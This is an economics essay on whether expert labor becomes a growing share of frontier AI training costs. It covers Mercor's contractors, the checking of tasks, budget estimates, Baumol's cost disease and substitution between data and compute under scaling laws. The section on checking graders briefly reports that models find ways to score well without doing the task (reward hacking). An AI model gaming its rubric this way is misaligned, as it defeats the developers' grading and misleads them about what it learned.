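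Catching up can be cheaper still. Foody concedes that a model weaker than Kimi K3 can learn from tasks that K3 writes, without an expert. He argues that the strongest models still need human experts because he thinks these models cannot reliably identify their own mistakes. He suggests that if Anthropic's Fable wrote the criteria for improving Fable, perhaps half would be wrong, which is too noisy for training. His company's business depends on this claim, but it also reasonably describes why grading is hard.

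So the price of reaching a fixed level of capability probably falls, as it does for compute, while the next improvement at the frontier requires longer tasks and scarcer experts. The premise is right about an expert's hour and probably right about tasks at the frontier, but probably wrong about abilities that other models already have.

### How many experts there are

If developers need many more expert hours, they might also run short of people. Foody says Mercor's contractors worked 2.5 million hours in the second quarter of 2026. A full-time employee works about 500 hours in a quarter, so that equals about 5,000 full-time workers. If the hours grew 2.4 times a year, as fast as the cost of frontier training runs has grown, Mercor alone would need the equivalent of about 400,000 full-time workers after five years. At $90 an hour, their pay would come to about $72 billion a year.

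So far, the supply of expert work has grown with little increase in price. Mercor was paying contractors over $1.5 million a day in autumn 2025, as Data Phoenix reported, and more than $4 million a day by August 2026, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). At the average hourly rates, those payments bought about 17,600 and 44,400 hours of work a day. Hours grew about 2.5-fold while the average rate rose only 6%.

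However, both reports give the number of contractors as about 30,000. If that is right, Mercor grew mainly by giving its contractors more work, from about four hours a week each to about ten. Their hours can grow only about another fourfold before they are working full time. A lawyer who is happy to earn $90 an hour on a few evenings may also want considerably more to leave a law firm. Pay could therefore rise faster in later doublings, even though it barely moved during the first few.

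There are many more people to recruit. Mercor advertises a network of over 5 million experts. About 1.5 million people working ten hours a week could do the work of 400,000 full-time employees. Many of the 5 million may be unsuitable or unavailable, and Mercor's competitors want the same people. Even so, the total number of educated professionals does not seem to be the main limit. Shortages are more likely in small fields, where a developer may need a few dozen people who all have good jobs already.

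The people who build tasks worry more about supervision. One founder told Barber and Denain that finding experts isn't that hard, but managing them and checking their work is. Another said the difficulty of producing more tasks at the required quality limited the company's revenue. A researcher said it was hard to find people to oversee the process, to motivate contractors, and to make sure they weren't just using language models. When a contractor pastes in a model's answer, the developer pays an expert's rate for something it could have generated itself for very little money.

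Checking a grader takes substantial work. Foody says Mercor runs ten attempts at a task, scores them with the rubric, and then has some combination of AI systems and people check whether the scores are right. The rubric has to rank good and bad work correctly even when a model takes an approach the rubric's author never considered. Models also find ways to score well without doing the task, which is known as reward hacking, and one founder quoted by Barber and Denain said it takes "many many iterations" to rule this out.

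The size of these projects adds to the problem. Sacra reports that a single Mercor project can involve more than 5,000 contractors, and that the company has over 400 full-time employees and more than 30,000 contractors active each week. That is up to about 75 contractors per employee, so software or other contractors must do much of the checking. Contractors who check work come from the same limited supply of experts.

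Poor quality raises the price of a task even if wages stay the same:

cost per usable task = (cost of writing + cost of checking) ÷ share of tasks that pass

Suppose a task takes ten hours to write and three to check, all at $100 an hour. If 80% of tasks pass the check, each usable task costs $1,625. If a vendor expands too quickly and only 50% pass, each costs $2,600. A faulty task that passes the check can cost even more, because the developer may spend $2,400 of compute on it, by Erdil and colleagues' estimate, and train the model to do the wrong thing.

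## How much of the cost of a frontier model is expert labor

Developers don't publish how much of a model's ability comes from experts, so it is hard to test the first premise, that a growing part of the gains depends on them. Spending is easier to trace, and estimates of what developers spend on expert data range from about a tenth to three times what they spend on compute. The estimates differ mostly in how much compute they include. Some much higher ratios are based on what the data would have cost to produce, whether or not anyone paid for it.

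### Three times the cost of the final run

Zhu and Kang give the highest estimate of actual spending. They compared the total 2024 revenue of the main data-labeling companies, including Scale AI, Surge AI, Mercor and Labelbox, with the total compute cost of the final training runs of leading models released that year, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Mistral Large, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 2. The revenue was about 3.1 times the compute cost.

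The two totals don't cover the same activity. The vendors' revenue came from all their customers, for use in any model or experiment, while the compute total leaves out all the work before each final run. None of the six models is from Google, although Dataconomy lists Google among the key customers that Scale AI later lost. These differences all raise the ratio. Vendor revenue also leaves out any experts whom developers hire directly, which lowers the ratio.

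Vendors also spend some of their revenue on compute rather than labor. Foody (2026) says in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that Mercor spends three times as much on running AI models as on its employees' salaries.

Zhu and Kang also report that data-labeling costs grew 88-fold from 2023 to 2024, while compute costs grew 1.3-fold. They attribute the 88-fold increase largely to Mercor and don't expect such growth to continue. The whole market can hardly have grown that much. Scale AI had revenue of about $870 million in 2024 and Surge reported $1.2 billion, so 88-fold growth would mean the two together took in only about $24 million in 2023.

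Mercor was also too small to move the total much, since its annualized revenue only reached $100 million in March 2025. The figure is probably an average of the companies' separate growth rates. If three vendors double their sales and a tiny fourth grows 100-fold, the average is more than 26-fold, even though total sales only slightly more than double.

### Counting the experiments too

The ratio of 3.1 becomes very different when the comparison is with all of a developer's research compute, which is everything except the compute that serves customers. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated the share of that compute that goes to final runs at three companies. The last column of the table applies Zhu and Kang's ratio to each company.

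| Company and period | Research compute | Share spent on final runs | 3.1 times final runs, as a multiple of research compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | 0.30 |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | 0.38 |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | 0.70 |

If OpenAI's share is typical, data that costs three times as much as the final runs costs only about 30% as much as research compute. The two would cost the same only if the final runs took 32% of research compute. MiniMax comes closest to that share, but much of its total comes from its Hailuo video models, whose training cost is very uncertain. Without them, its share falls to 12.2%. That figure is somewhat too low because Denain and Wu could not also remove the research behind those models.

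OpenAI's 9.6% is uncertain too. Epoch AI started from press reports that OpenAI spent $3 billion on training compute in 2024. OpenAI also recorded $1 billion for research compute, which was one year's portion of a cost spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years and so counted $2 billion. The share would be about 8% if the cost was spread over three years, and about 12% if it wasn't spread at all.

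GPT-4.5 also accounts for most of the cost of the final runs. Epoch AI assumed that it used 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The middle of those ranges gives about $390 million, out of roughly $480 million for all the final runs. In a year without such a large model, the share could have been much smaller.

### What OpenAI expected to pay

OpenAI expected to spend $500 million on training data "this year" and $200 million a year by the end of the decade, according to PC Gamer's *OpenAI's internal documents predict $14 billion loss in 2026 according to report*. The article presents the forecast as new, but "this year" is almost certainly 2024, because the article's other numbers match those in *OpenAI Projections Imply Losses Tripling to $14 Billion in 2026* (Weinberg, October 2024).

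OpenAI therefore spent about as much on data as on final training runs in 2024, and a tenth as much as on research compute. Zhu and Kang's ratio would have implied about $1.5 billion. OpenAI probably spent less than $500 million on expert labor, since it was also signing many licensing deals with media companies, as The Decoder's *OpenAI investors face high risks, internal forecasts show* points out.

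OpenAI expected its data costs to fall, but within a year it was forecasting a large increase. ForkLog's *Office AI*, which summarizes reporting from 2025, puts the forecast for experts and RL environments at about $1 billion in 2025 and $8 billion in 2030. The newer forecast doesn't mention licensed text, so the two may not cover the same costs. But the change fits the move toward training on professional tasks, which had barely begun when OpenAI made the first forecast.

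Compute spending was growing at about the same pace. OpenAI expected to spend over $9 billion on training in 2025 and perhaps $19 billion in 2026, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI has reportedly misjudged its cash burn by $80 billion*. Expert data therefore came to about 11% of training spending in 2025, close to the 10% of the year before, even though its dollar cost had doubled.

The forecasts for later years don't show a rising share either. If spending on expert data grows from $1 billion to $8 billion in five years, or about 1.5 times a year, it would total about $21 billion from 2026 to 2030. In 2026 OpenAI projected training expenses of nearly $440 billion by the end of the decade, according to The Decoder. If that is a cumulative total, expert data would be about 5% of it. OpenAI may also have raised its data forecast since 2025, which would make the share larger.

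Accounts of actual spending are less detailed. Zitron's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* reports from audited documents that OpenAI spent $19.18 billion on research and development in 2025, of which $10.59 billion went to Microsoft, probably for training compute. The other $8.6 billion had to cover researchers, data, and any compute from other suppliers. That could easily include the planned $1 billion for experts and environments, but Zitron gives no figure for data that would confirm it.

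### Room in other budgets

Other developers' accounts don't list expert data separately either, but they do put an upper limit on its cost. Epoch AI divided the expenses of Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai into compute, staff and other costs. In the first nine months of 2025, MiniMax spent $142 million on research compute and $86 million on other costs. In the first half of the year, Z.ai spent $183 million on research compute and $48 million on other costs. Those smaller amounts also covered marketing, rent and other purchases, so expert data must have cost less than that, unless the companies employed the experts as staff.

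Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research compute in 2025, $2.7 billion on serving customers, and $2.9 billion on everything else, including staff and expert data. It could not separate out staff costs, but even if they were zero, expert data would have cost at most about 0.7 times as much as research compute.

A more realistic estimate uses the $1 billion that Anthropic reportedly discussed spending on RL environments in the year after September 2025, a figure Barber and Denain cite. Epoch AI's figures, combined with Sacra's for 2026, put Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense over roughly that year at about $21 billion. If half of that went to research, the $1 billion would again be about a tenth of research compute. Other expert data would add to the total, and Anthropic may have spent more or less on environments than it discussed.

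### Vendors and developers in 2026

Spending on both expert labor and compute had grown by the first half of 2026. Mercor's gross revenue in those six months was $614 million, 70% more than in all of 2025, according to The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. About two thirds of Mercor's revenue goes to contractors, according to 茄子's Chinese summary of that report, *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (2026). That would put contractor pay at roughly $410 million. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense over the same period was $8.945 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026).

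Mercor's payments to contractors equal less than 5% of Anthropic's expenses, but that percentage isn't the share of any one developer's costs that goes to expert labor. Mercor sells to many developers, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Anthropic buys from many vendors. Anthropic's expenses also include running Claude for customers, which has little to do with how the company trains its models.

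Mercor received 91% of its revenue, or about $559 million, from makers of general-purpose models. If there were five vendors of that size, and OpenAI and Anthropic bought everything they sold to such companies, the two would spend $2.8 billion on expert data. Half of OpenAI's projected $19 billion for 2026, plus half of Anthropic's expense for the six months, comes to about $14 billion of research compute. Expert data would then cost a fifth as much as research compute. This estimate is deliberately high, because it assigns every other developer's purchases to these two.

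Mercor's revenue has been growing faster than Anthropic's spending on compute. Mercor's average monthly revenue was 3.4 times as high in the first half of 2026 as in 2025. The midpoints of those periods are nine months apart, so revenue grew about fivefold per year, compared with 3.8-fold for Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense. But one vendor's sales can grow much faster than the market, and SiliconANGLE (2025) suggested that Mercor had gained customers who left Scale AI after Meta bought 49% of it in June 2025. Using Mercor's growth to measure total spending on experts would therefore repeat the problem with the 88-fold figure.

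### What the data would have cost

Some of the most striking ratios use replacement cost, which is what it would cost to pay people to produce a dataset from scratch, regardless of what the developer paid. Zhu and Kang's second piece of evidence uses it for M1, a model MiniMax trained on about 140,000 samples with $500,000 of compute. The company didn't publish what the samples cost, so Zhu and Kang assumed $100 each, for a total of $14 million, or 28 times the cost of the compute.

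Zhu and Kang make the same calculation for SkyRL-SQL, a model that writes database queries. Its 600 examples would have cost about $60,000, which is 167 times the $360 cost of compute. They argue that even if their prices are ten times too high, the data still costs about three times as much as the compute for M1 and 17 times as much for SkyRL-SQL.

But the prices could be wrong by much more than that. A sample costs almost nothing if a developer collects it from an existing source or has another model write it, and Zhu and Kang acknowledge that their $100 figure applies only to human labeling. The compute figures in these examples also cover only the last stage of training. The $360 for SkyRL-SQL leaves out most of the compute behind it, which went into the model its developers started from. For M1, even the full $14 million would be only a tenth of what MiniMax spent on research compute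 for the year.

*The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* estimates what it would cost to pay people to write as much pretraining text as each of 64 language models used. The models were released between 2016 and 2024. Kandpal and Raffel assumed that people write 30 words a minute and earn $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage of 167 countries. At that rate, a thousand words cost about $2.14 and a trillion words about $2.1 billion.

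Kandpal and Raffel chose these assumptions to make the estimate low. Thirty words a minute is a slow typing speed, but it leaves almost no time to think. By the same method, the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* would cost $85,560, whereas its fifteenth edition cost $32 million before printing, nearly 400 times as much. Even with these low estimates, the datasets would typically have cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as training the models. The ratio was about 300 for GPT-4 and about 6,000 for DeepSeek-V3, which was unusually cheap to train. Three of the ten companies in the study would have owed more for their data than their annual revenue.

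Kandpal and Raffel use these figures to argue that developers should pay the writers. The figures are much weaker evidence of what developers would pay if they had to, because a company facing a $10 billion bill for text would buy less of it and choose more carefully. Most of the text also came from people who were not writing as experts, so the study doesn't measure expert labor specifically. It does show that the price paid for an input can be a poor guide to its importance, since developers got most of this text for free and could not have built their models without it.

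### How a small cost can hold up progress

A cost share shows how sensitive total spending is to a price. If expert data is 10% of a developer's spending and its price doubles, buying the same amount raises total spending by 10%. The share doesn't show how much worse the model would be with less expert data, which depends on how well compute can make up for the missing data.

Suppose a developer spends $9 million on rollouts and $1 million on tasks, and a model can learn only so much from each task. If half the tasks are broken, the developer has wasted $500,000 on tasks, or 5% of its budget. The $4.5 million of compute meant for those tasks is also wasted, and the model learns about half as much. If extra attempts at the remaining tasks worked as well as new tasks, the loss would be close to 5%.

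Erdil and colleagues think the first case is closer to the truth, and compare cheap tasks to cheap tires on a Ferrari. In August 2025, when an attempt at a frontier task took about 100,000 tokens, they calculated that a developer would spend about $480 on compute for each task over its lifetime. They concluded that it made little sense to pay much less than $500 per task, and expected that amount to rise about fivefold within a year. At their later figure of $2,400 of compute per task, the usual task prices of $200 to $2,000 would make up 8% to 45% of the combined cost. Most of that range is above the company-wide share, because a company also pays for training on general text and for experiments.

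If expert data is badly needed and cheap relative to compute, developers should be willing to pay much more for it. A developer that spends a tenth as much on data as on research compute could double its data spending and raise the combined bill by only 9%. But Mercor's hourly rates have barely risen as its contractors worked far more hours, so expert hours in general don't seem to be very scarce.

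Any shortage is more likely to be of the supervision needed to turn experts' hours into reliable tasks. Such a shortage can keep spending low, because vendors can't sell more good tasks than they can produce, however many their customers want. A small data budget could therefore mean either that developers need little expert data or that they can't get enough of it.

An experiment could separate these explanations better than a budget can. A developer would train two copies of the same model with equal compute, one on tasks written by experts and the other on tasks written by a different model, and compare their performance on real work. When Mercor trained GLM 4.7, it compared the result only with the model before that training. The improvement shows that training on the tasks worked, but not how much of the gain depended on experts writing them.

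## Baumol's cost disease and when it applies to AI training

The argument's fourth premise, that compute cannot fully replace expert work, determines whether experts take up a growing share of the budget as chips get cheaper. In the 1960s, William Baumol and William Bowen developed an economic model of how that can happen while studying the finances of the performing arts.

### The string quartet

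A 45-minute Schubert quartet takes four musicians a total of three hours' work. Baumol and Bowen used this example, quoted in New Music USA's *New Music Economics (Part 2)*, to point out that nobody has found a way to perform the quartet with much less labor. Factories, meanwhile, have needed less and less labor for each item they make.

Baumol (1967), in *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth*, turned the observation into a model of an economy with two sectors. In sector 1, which includes the quartet, a worker always produces the same amount. In sector 2, which includes the factories, output per worker grows at a rate r. If the sectors employ L₁ and L₂ workers, their outputs at time t are

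Y₁ = a L₁

Y₂ = b L₂ e^(rt)

where a and b are constants. Baumol assumes that labor is the only cost and that both sectors pay the same wage, since musicians would otherwise leave for the factories sooner or later. He also lets the wage grow as fast as factory productivity, so that it equals W e^(rt). Dividing each sector's wage bill by its output gives the cost of one unit:

C₁ = W e^(rt) / a

C₂ = W / b

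C₁ / C₂ = (b / a) e^(rt)

In the factories, higher productivity offsets the higher wage, so the unit cost stays the same. The quartet's productivity doesn't rise, so the cost of a performance rises with wages. Suppose everyone earns $50 an hour, and a bicycle and a quartet performance each take three hours of labor, so both cost $150. If wages and factory productivity grow 2% a year for 50 years, the bicycle will take 67 minutes of labor and still cost $150, while the performance will cost $404.

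The wage cancels out of the ratio C₁ / C₂, so the performance becomes relatively more expensive even if wages never rise. This is the version of the cost disease that matters for AI training, because cheaper chips do little to raise a lawyer's pay.

What happens next depends on the buyers. If people always divide their spending between concerts and bicycles in the same way, they will buy fewer and fewer concerts for each bicycle. If they insist on a fixed number of concerts per bicycle, workers have to move from the factories to the concert halls. Baumol shows that the economy's growth rate is then

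r / (1 + K e^(rt))

where K is the ratio of sector 1 workers to sector 2 workers at the start. If half of all workers start in each sector and r is 2%, the economy grows 1% in the first year. After 50 years it grows about 0.5% a year, and 73% of workers are musicians.

Expert work fits this model only partly. Baumol put teaching and live music in the slow sector because the labor is itself the product, so parents see a larger class as a worse one. His contrasting example is an air conditioner, whose buyer neither knows nor cares how many hours of labor went into it. A developer that buys due-diligence tasks is closer to the air conditioner's buyer. It wants a model that can do due diligence, and it loses nothing if ten lawyers with good software write as many useful tasks as a hundred lawyers without it. How fast experts' productivity rises is therefore an open question, unlike the quartet's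 productivity, which is limited because the players' labor is the product.

Baumol's model also leaves out every input except labor, as Vincent (2026) points out in *You Don't Understand the 'Chart of the Century'*. Concerts and bicycles are separate products, and neither is needed to make the other. An AI developer combines expert work and compute to make a single product, so it can change the mix of the two, which Baumol's concertgoers can't do.

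### One developer, two inputs

Baumol later took up this case, using computing as his example. In the 1970s, hardware prices fell steeply, but people still had to write the software and maintain the machines. In *Information Technology and the Service Sector*, Baumol cites estimates that labor's share of computing budgets rose from perhaps 20% to about 80% in that decade.

How far the share moves depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ. If an hour of expert work becomes 1% more expensive relative to compute, a developer uses about σ% fewer expert hours per operation. The usual way to build this into a model is a production function with constant elasticity, which Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, apply to AI research. For AI training it would be

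Q = [γ C^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) H^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

where Q is the amount of useful training, C is the number of operations, H is hours of expert work, and γ is a weight between 0 and 1. Let p be the price of an operation and w the price of an expert's hour. The cheapest way to get a given Q is to buy both inputs until the last dollar spent on each adds the same amount, which happens when

H / C = [(1−γ)/γ × p/w]^σ

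Multiplying both sides by w/p turns quantities into spending:

expert spending / compute spending = [(1−γ)/γ]^σ × (w/p)^(1−σ)

The lowest cost of one unit of training is then

c = [γ^σ p^(1−σ) + (1−γ)^σ w^(1−σ)]^(1/(1−σ))

The exponent 1 − σ determines whether there is a cost disease. If σ is above 1, the exponent is negative, and experts' share of spending shrinks as their time becomes more expensive relative to compute. If σ is exactly 1, the share stays constant. The two functions with 1 − σ or σ − 1 in a denominator then need a different form, but the result for spending still holds. If σ is below 1, the share grows. As σ nears 0, the developer must use experts and compute in nearly fixed proportions, so the ratio of expert spending to compute spending rises almost in proportion to the relative price of expert time.

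The formula gives a rough estimate of the elasticity for the 1970s. The ratio of labor to hardware spending went from 1:4 to 4:1, a 16-fold rise. If hardware prices fell by a factor of 1.5 every year, the rate implied by Roodman and Bye's long-run comparison, they fell by a factor of about 58 over the decade. Solving 16 = 58^(1−σ) gives an elasticity of about 0.3. Rising wages would raise that estimate. Organizations were probably also writing more ambitious software by the end of the decade, which would raise labor's share whatever the elasticity was.

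### Ten years of cheaper compute

Suppose experts account for 10% of the cost of training at the start. Compute halves in price every two years, a little slower than the hardware trend, and expert pay rises 3% a year. The cost of a fixed amount of training changes at the average of the two rates, weighted by each input's share of the cost. It is easiest to do this in log points, which simply add up from year to year. Halving every two years is a fall of 0.347 log points a year, so total cost at first falls by

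0.9 × 0.347 − 0.1 × 0.03 = 0.31 log points a year

or about 27%. After ten years compute costs a thirty-second of what it did, expert pay is up by about 35%, and an hour of expert work costs as much as 43 times more operations than before.

| Elasticity | Expert share of cost after ten years | Yearly fall in cost by then, in log points | Total fall in cost over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.3% | 0.35 | 29-fold |
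| 1 | 10% | 0.31 | 22-fold |
| 0.5 | 42% | 0.19 | 13-fold |
| Near 0 | 83% | 0.03 | 6-fold |

Even in the worst case, the cost of training falls to a sixth of its starting level over ten years. Most of that drop comes early, and by the end the cost is falling only about 3% a year. Extrapolating from the first few years would therefore greatly underestimate the cost in the tenth.

As long as the elasticity is below 1, raising it delays this outcome but doesn't prevent it. At an elasticity of 0.5, experts account for 83% of the cost after twenty years instead of ten, and at 0.9 it takes a century. Once their share passes 92%, their rising pay outweighs the savings on compute and total cost starts to increase. This happens after about 12 years at an elasticity near 0 and 25 years at 0.5.

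Experts' share of the cost rises sooner when compute gets cheaper faster. Suppose we count better algorithms as cheaper compute, and they reduce the operations needed by a factor of 3 a year on top of a 1.5-fold annual fall in hardware prices. At an elasticity of 0.5, experts reach 42% of the cost in about two and a half years. The total cost also falls much faster, so the developer is still better off.

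The example assumes that developers buy all their tasks new each time, that an expert takes as long to write a task in year ten as in year one, and that a unit of training always needs the same mix of inputs at given prices. All three assumptions are doubtful, and dropping the last one changes the result a great deal.

### What $2,400 of compute justifies

Mechanize's founders give the best-known argument that developers can't save on experts by spending more on compute. Erdil and colleagues' estimate of $2,400 of compute per task assumes that attempts will get longer. An attempt took about 20,000 tokens on SWE-bench Verified, an older programming benchmark, and about 100,000 on frontier tasks by August 2025. Epoch AI had found that lengths were growing fivefold a year, so Erdil and colleagues expected attempts to take 500,000 tokens a year later. They thought that using this much compute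 on each task would soon lead developers to pay a few thousand dollars per task, and to replace cheap contractors with full-time experts who spend months building up context. Mechanize sells tasks of this kind, so it would benefit if this prediction came true.

The $2,400 estimate is probably too high for a typical task. It values tokens at the price customers paid for Grok 4, because the developer could have sold the same computing time. But the list price includes a markup, and a developer with idle chips gives up less than the list price by using them. If the true cost is a third of the list price, the compute costs $800. Many training tasks are also much shorter than the hardest programming tasks.

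Even if the $2,400 is right, it doesn't tell a developer what to pay for a task. That depends on how much a better task improves learning. Suppose a developer spends m dollars on making each task and k dollars on compute for it, and the model learns an amount q(m) from it. Learning per dollar is q(m) / (k + m), which is highest when

m q′(m) / q(m) = m / (k + m)

The left side is the percentage gain in learning from spending 1% more on the task. The right side is the task's share of the combined cost. If spending 10% more on tasks improves learning by 5%, tasks should make up half the combined cost, or $2,400 each. If it improves learning by only 1%, they should make up a tenth, or $267 each. Both prices are roughly within the range developers already pay. The calculation is a good reason to avoid very cheap tasks, but it can't justify paying thousands of dollars per task unless the developer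 has measured how much quality matters.

Erdil and colleagues warn against skimping on either input, but that advice also holds at an elasticity of 1, where a developer who buys almost none of one input gets almost nothing. Their prediction that spending on the two will rise in proportion even suggests an elasticity of 1, at which a change in relative price leaves the spending ratio unchanged and there is no cost disease. But they expect spending on compute to rise because attempts get longer, so they may not have meant their prediction as a claim about prices.

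For small models, by contrast, labeling an example costs more than training on it. *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs* (2026) puts the compute for training on one example at between $0.00002 and $0.0003, for models of up to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Even a cheap model-written label costs about $0.001. Someone training a model that small therefore has good reason to economize on examples and spend more freely on compute.

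### How much data can compute replace?

To test the premise directly, a developer would have to vary expert data and compute separately and see which combinations produce equally good models. No company has published enough to do this for frontier models. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (2025), a research agenda, lists whether compute can substitute for data as an open question for economists. There are good measurements for general text, however.

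*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) describes an experiment with more than 400 models of different sizes, each trained on a different amount of text. The researchers measured each model's loss, which is how badly it predicts the next token, and fitted the formula

L = L₀ + A / N^α + B / D^β

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and L₀ is the loss that no model can avoid. People call this the Chinchilla scaling law, after a model in the same paper. It shows how much data a developer could save by making the model larger.

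Training takes about 6ND operations. For a given amount of compute, the loss is lowest when a 1% larger model would help exactly as much as 1% more data:

α A / N^α = β B / D^β

At that point, the part of the loss that the developer can still reduce is

A / N^α + B / D^β = (1 + β/α) B / D^β

Now let the model become infinitely large, so that A / N^α disappears. A smaller dataset D′ gives the same loss as before if B / D′^β = (1 + β/α) B / D^β, and therefore

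D / D′ = (1 + β/α)^(1/β)

The original estimates were α = 0.3392 and β = 0.2849, which give a factor of 8.5. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early. Their corrected exponents, 0.3478 and 0.3658, give a factor of 7.1. *The data black hole at the center of AI* uses a factor of about 10 to make the same argument, that larger models alone won't learn from as little data as people do.

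Compute is a good substitute for some of the data but a very poor one for the rest. With the original exponents, a developer can halve the data and reach the same loss with only 21% more compute. Cutting the data to a quarter takes 3.2 times as much compute, and cutting it to an eighth takes about 2,000 times as much.

The elasticity therefore changes along the way. Minimizing the combined cost of data and compute under the same formula gives

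σ = x / [x + α(1 + x) + β]

where x is the ratio of data spending to compute spending. When data makes up a tenth of the cost, the elasticity is only about 0.14, because a developer has little reason to economize on something so cheap. It is about 0.5 when data makes up half the cost, and it never exceeds 0.75.

Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, extend the formula to cover training on the same data repeatedly, with a term for overfitting, which is when a model memorizes its examples instead of learning from them. They then calculate the best split of a fixed budget between data and compute. As the price of data relative to compute rises 1,000-fold, from that of web text to that of expert labels, the developer buys about 140 times less data and makes about 1,250 passes over it instead of three. Even so, data's share of the budget rises from 12% to 86%, which implies an elasticity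 of about 0.45. But Bryant and Liu chose the overfitting constants to illustrate the method, so this is an example of how such a law can behave, not a measurement for real expert labels.

*The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) also cites the scaling laws as evidence of an elasticity below 1, because no amount of compute can push the loss below a certain floor when the dataset is fixed. These results agree partly because they come from similar formulas, so together they are not much stronger evidence than the original experiment.

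### Better methods, and other kinds of data

The floor also depends on how people train the model. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) asked how good a model could get from 200 million tokens of web text with unlimited compute. With standard methods, adding more parameters or more passes over the data eventually made the model worse. They fixed this by raising weight decay, a setting that discourages memorizing, to as much as 30 times its usual strength. Averaging the predictions of many separately trained models helped more than training one very large model.

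They extrapolated their results to infinitely many infinitely large models and estimate that standard methods would need 5.17 times as much data to do as well. The gain was larger on specialized text. When they continued a model's training on mathematics, 4 billion tokens with their methods beat the full 73 billion with default methods, which they describe as a 17.5-fold improvement in data efficiency.

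Researchers can make compute a better substitute for data than the Chinchilla law suggests. This matters for the premise because developers have a strong incentive to look for such methods as expert time becomes relatively expensive. But the saving here is limited to 5.17-fold, and each further saving requires a new idea.

It is hard to say whether expert data is easier or harder to replace than text. One reason it might be harder is that web text is repetitive, so a developer that lost a random half of it would still have most of the same facts, phrased differently. Expert data is much more specific. Patel's examples include job listings for people who turn legacy documents into polished Word files, and for lawyers who write realistic securities filings. Spending extra compute on the Word files won't make up for missing securities filings.

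The loss on web text is also an average over everything people write. A developer buys expert data to fix a particular weakness, which may barely affect that average. A model could reach the same loss with an eighth of the data and still lack the skill the developer wanted.

By contrast, a reinforcement learning task can produce as many different attempts, or rollouts, as a developer will pay for, while a page of text has a fixed number of words. *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the number of tasks, the number of environments, and the number of rollouts per task-environment pair as three separate quantities. A developer can add useful rollouts with compute alone, as long as the model sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails.

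A larger model can also get more out of the same training. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) reports that, among models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters trained on mathematics, larger models consistently learned more efficiently than smaller ones and did better with equal compute.

Variety in training environments also shows signs of diminishing returns. *Agent-World* (2026) trained models in 0, 10, 100, 500, 1,000 and 1,978 environments and tested them on four kinds of tool use. The average score rose from 18.4% with no environments to 38.5% with all of them, but most of the improvement came before 500, so a developer that stopped there would have lost fairly little. This doesn't give an elasticity, because nobody checked whether spending the same money on more rollouts would have closed the gap.

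Graders are the hardest part to replace. Without some way to tell good attempts from bad ones, a model learns nothing from its rollouts, however many the developer runs. Compute can replace the expert grader only if a model can do the grading. Some evidence suggests that this works for simpler judgments. *Human or Synthetic?* (2026) finds that, with a fixed budget for data on which of two answers is better, model-written data performs well at a small fraction of the cost of human data. If models could do the same for due diligence, the elasticity would be well above 1, and the scaling laws for human-written text would no longer be a good guide.

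### Researchers, experiments and the cost of an attempt

The only direct estimates from frontier companies are for a different kind of labor, their own staff. Whitfill and Wu studied how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek combined staff with research compute between 2014 and 2024, to learn whether AI systems that do research could speed up progress without more chips. The formula for H / C implies that compute per employee rises by σ% when wages rise 1% relative to the price of compute, so they estimated σ by regressing compute per employee on that relative wage.

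The estimated elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute was 2.58 in one version of the model and −0.10 in another. The first estimate would make them strong substitutes. The second is impossible in theory, but it is statistically indistinguishable from 0, which would mean that neither can replace the other at all.

The two versions measure compute differently. The version that gives 2.58 measures it in operations. Operations got much cheaper relative to wages, and companies used far more of them per employee, as expected if compute and labor were substitutes. The other version measures compute by how many experiments a company could run at the scale of its largest models. Models grew so quickly that the price of such an experiment rose faster than wages, even though each operation got cheaper. Companies did not replace these experiments with more employees, so compute and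 labor look like complements.

Neither number is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had 27 observations, each for one company in one year. They had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. They acknowledge that this assumes the number of frontier experiments never changed, which could badly distort the estimate of −0.10. Epoch AI's breakdown of OpenAI's spending suggests that the ratio was far from a third even in 2024, at least if training compute means final runs. A ratio that changed over the years would bias both estimates, though an error of constant size would not.

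The higher estimate is also less stable than it looks, ranging from 0.89 to 2.77 in their checks. The 0.89 comes from calculating the price of compute differently, and it is slightly below 1 but not statistically distinguishable from it. Theorists are already building models without a better estimate. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), for instance, assumes in its model that research tasks are complements.

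A lawyer who writes rubrics does different work from a researcher who plans experiments, so neither estimate applies directly to expert data, but the disagreement over what to count still does. The worked example used the price of an operation, which falls every year. But a task needs rollouts, and at the frontier those have been getting longer. If a rollout takes five times as many tokens each year and an operation gets 1.5 times cheaper, the cost of a rollout rises about 3.3-fold a year, assuming that each token takes as many operations as before. Expert pay rises about 4% a year, so expert time is quickly getting cheaper relative to rollouts.

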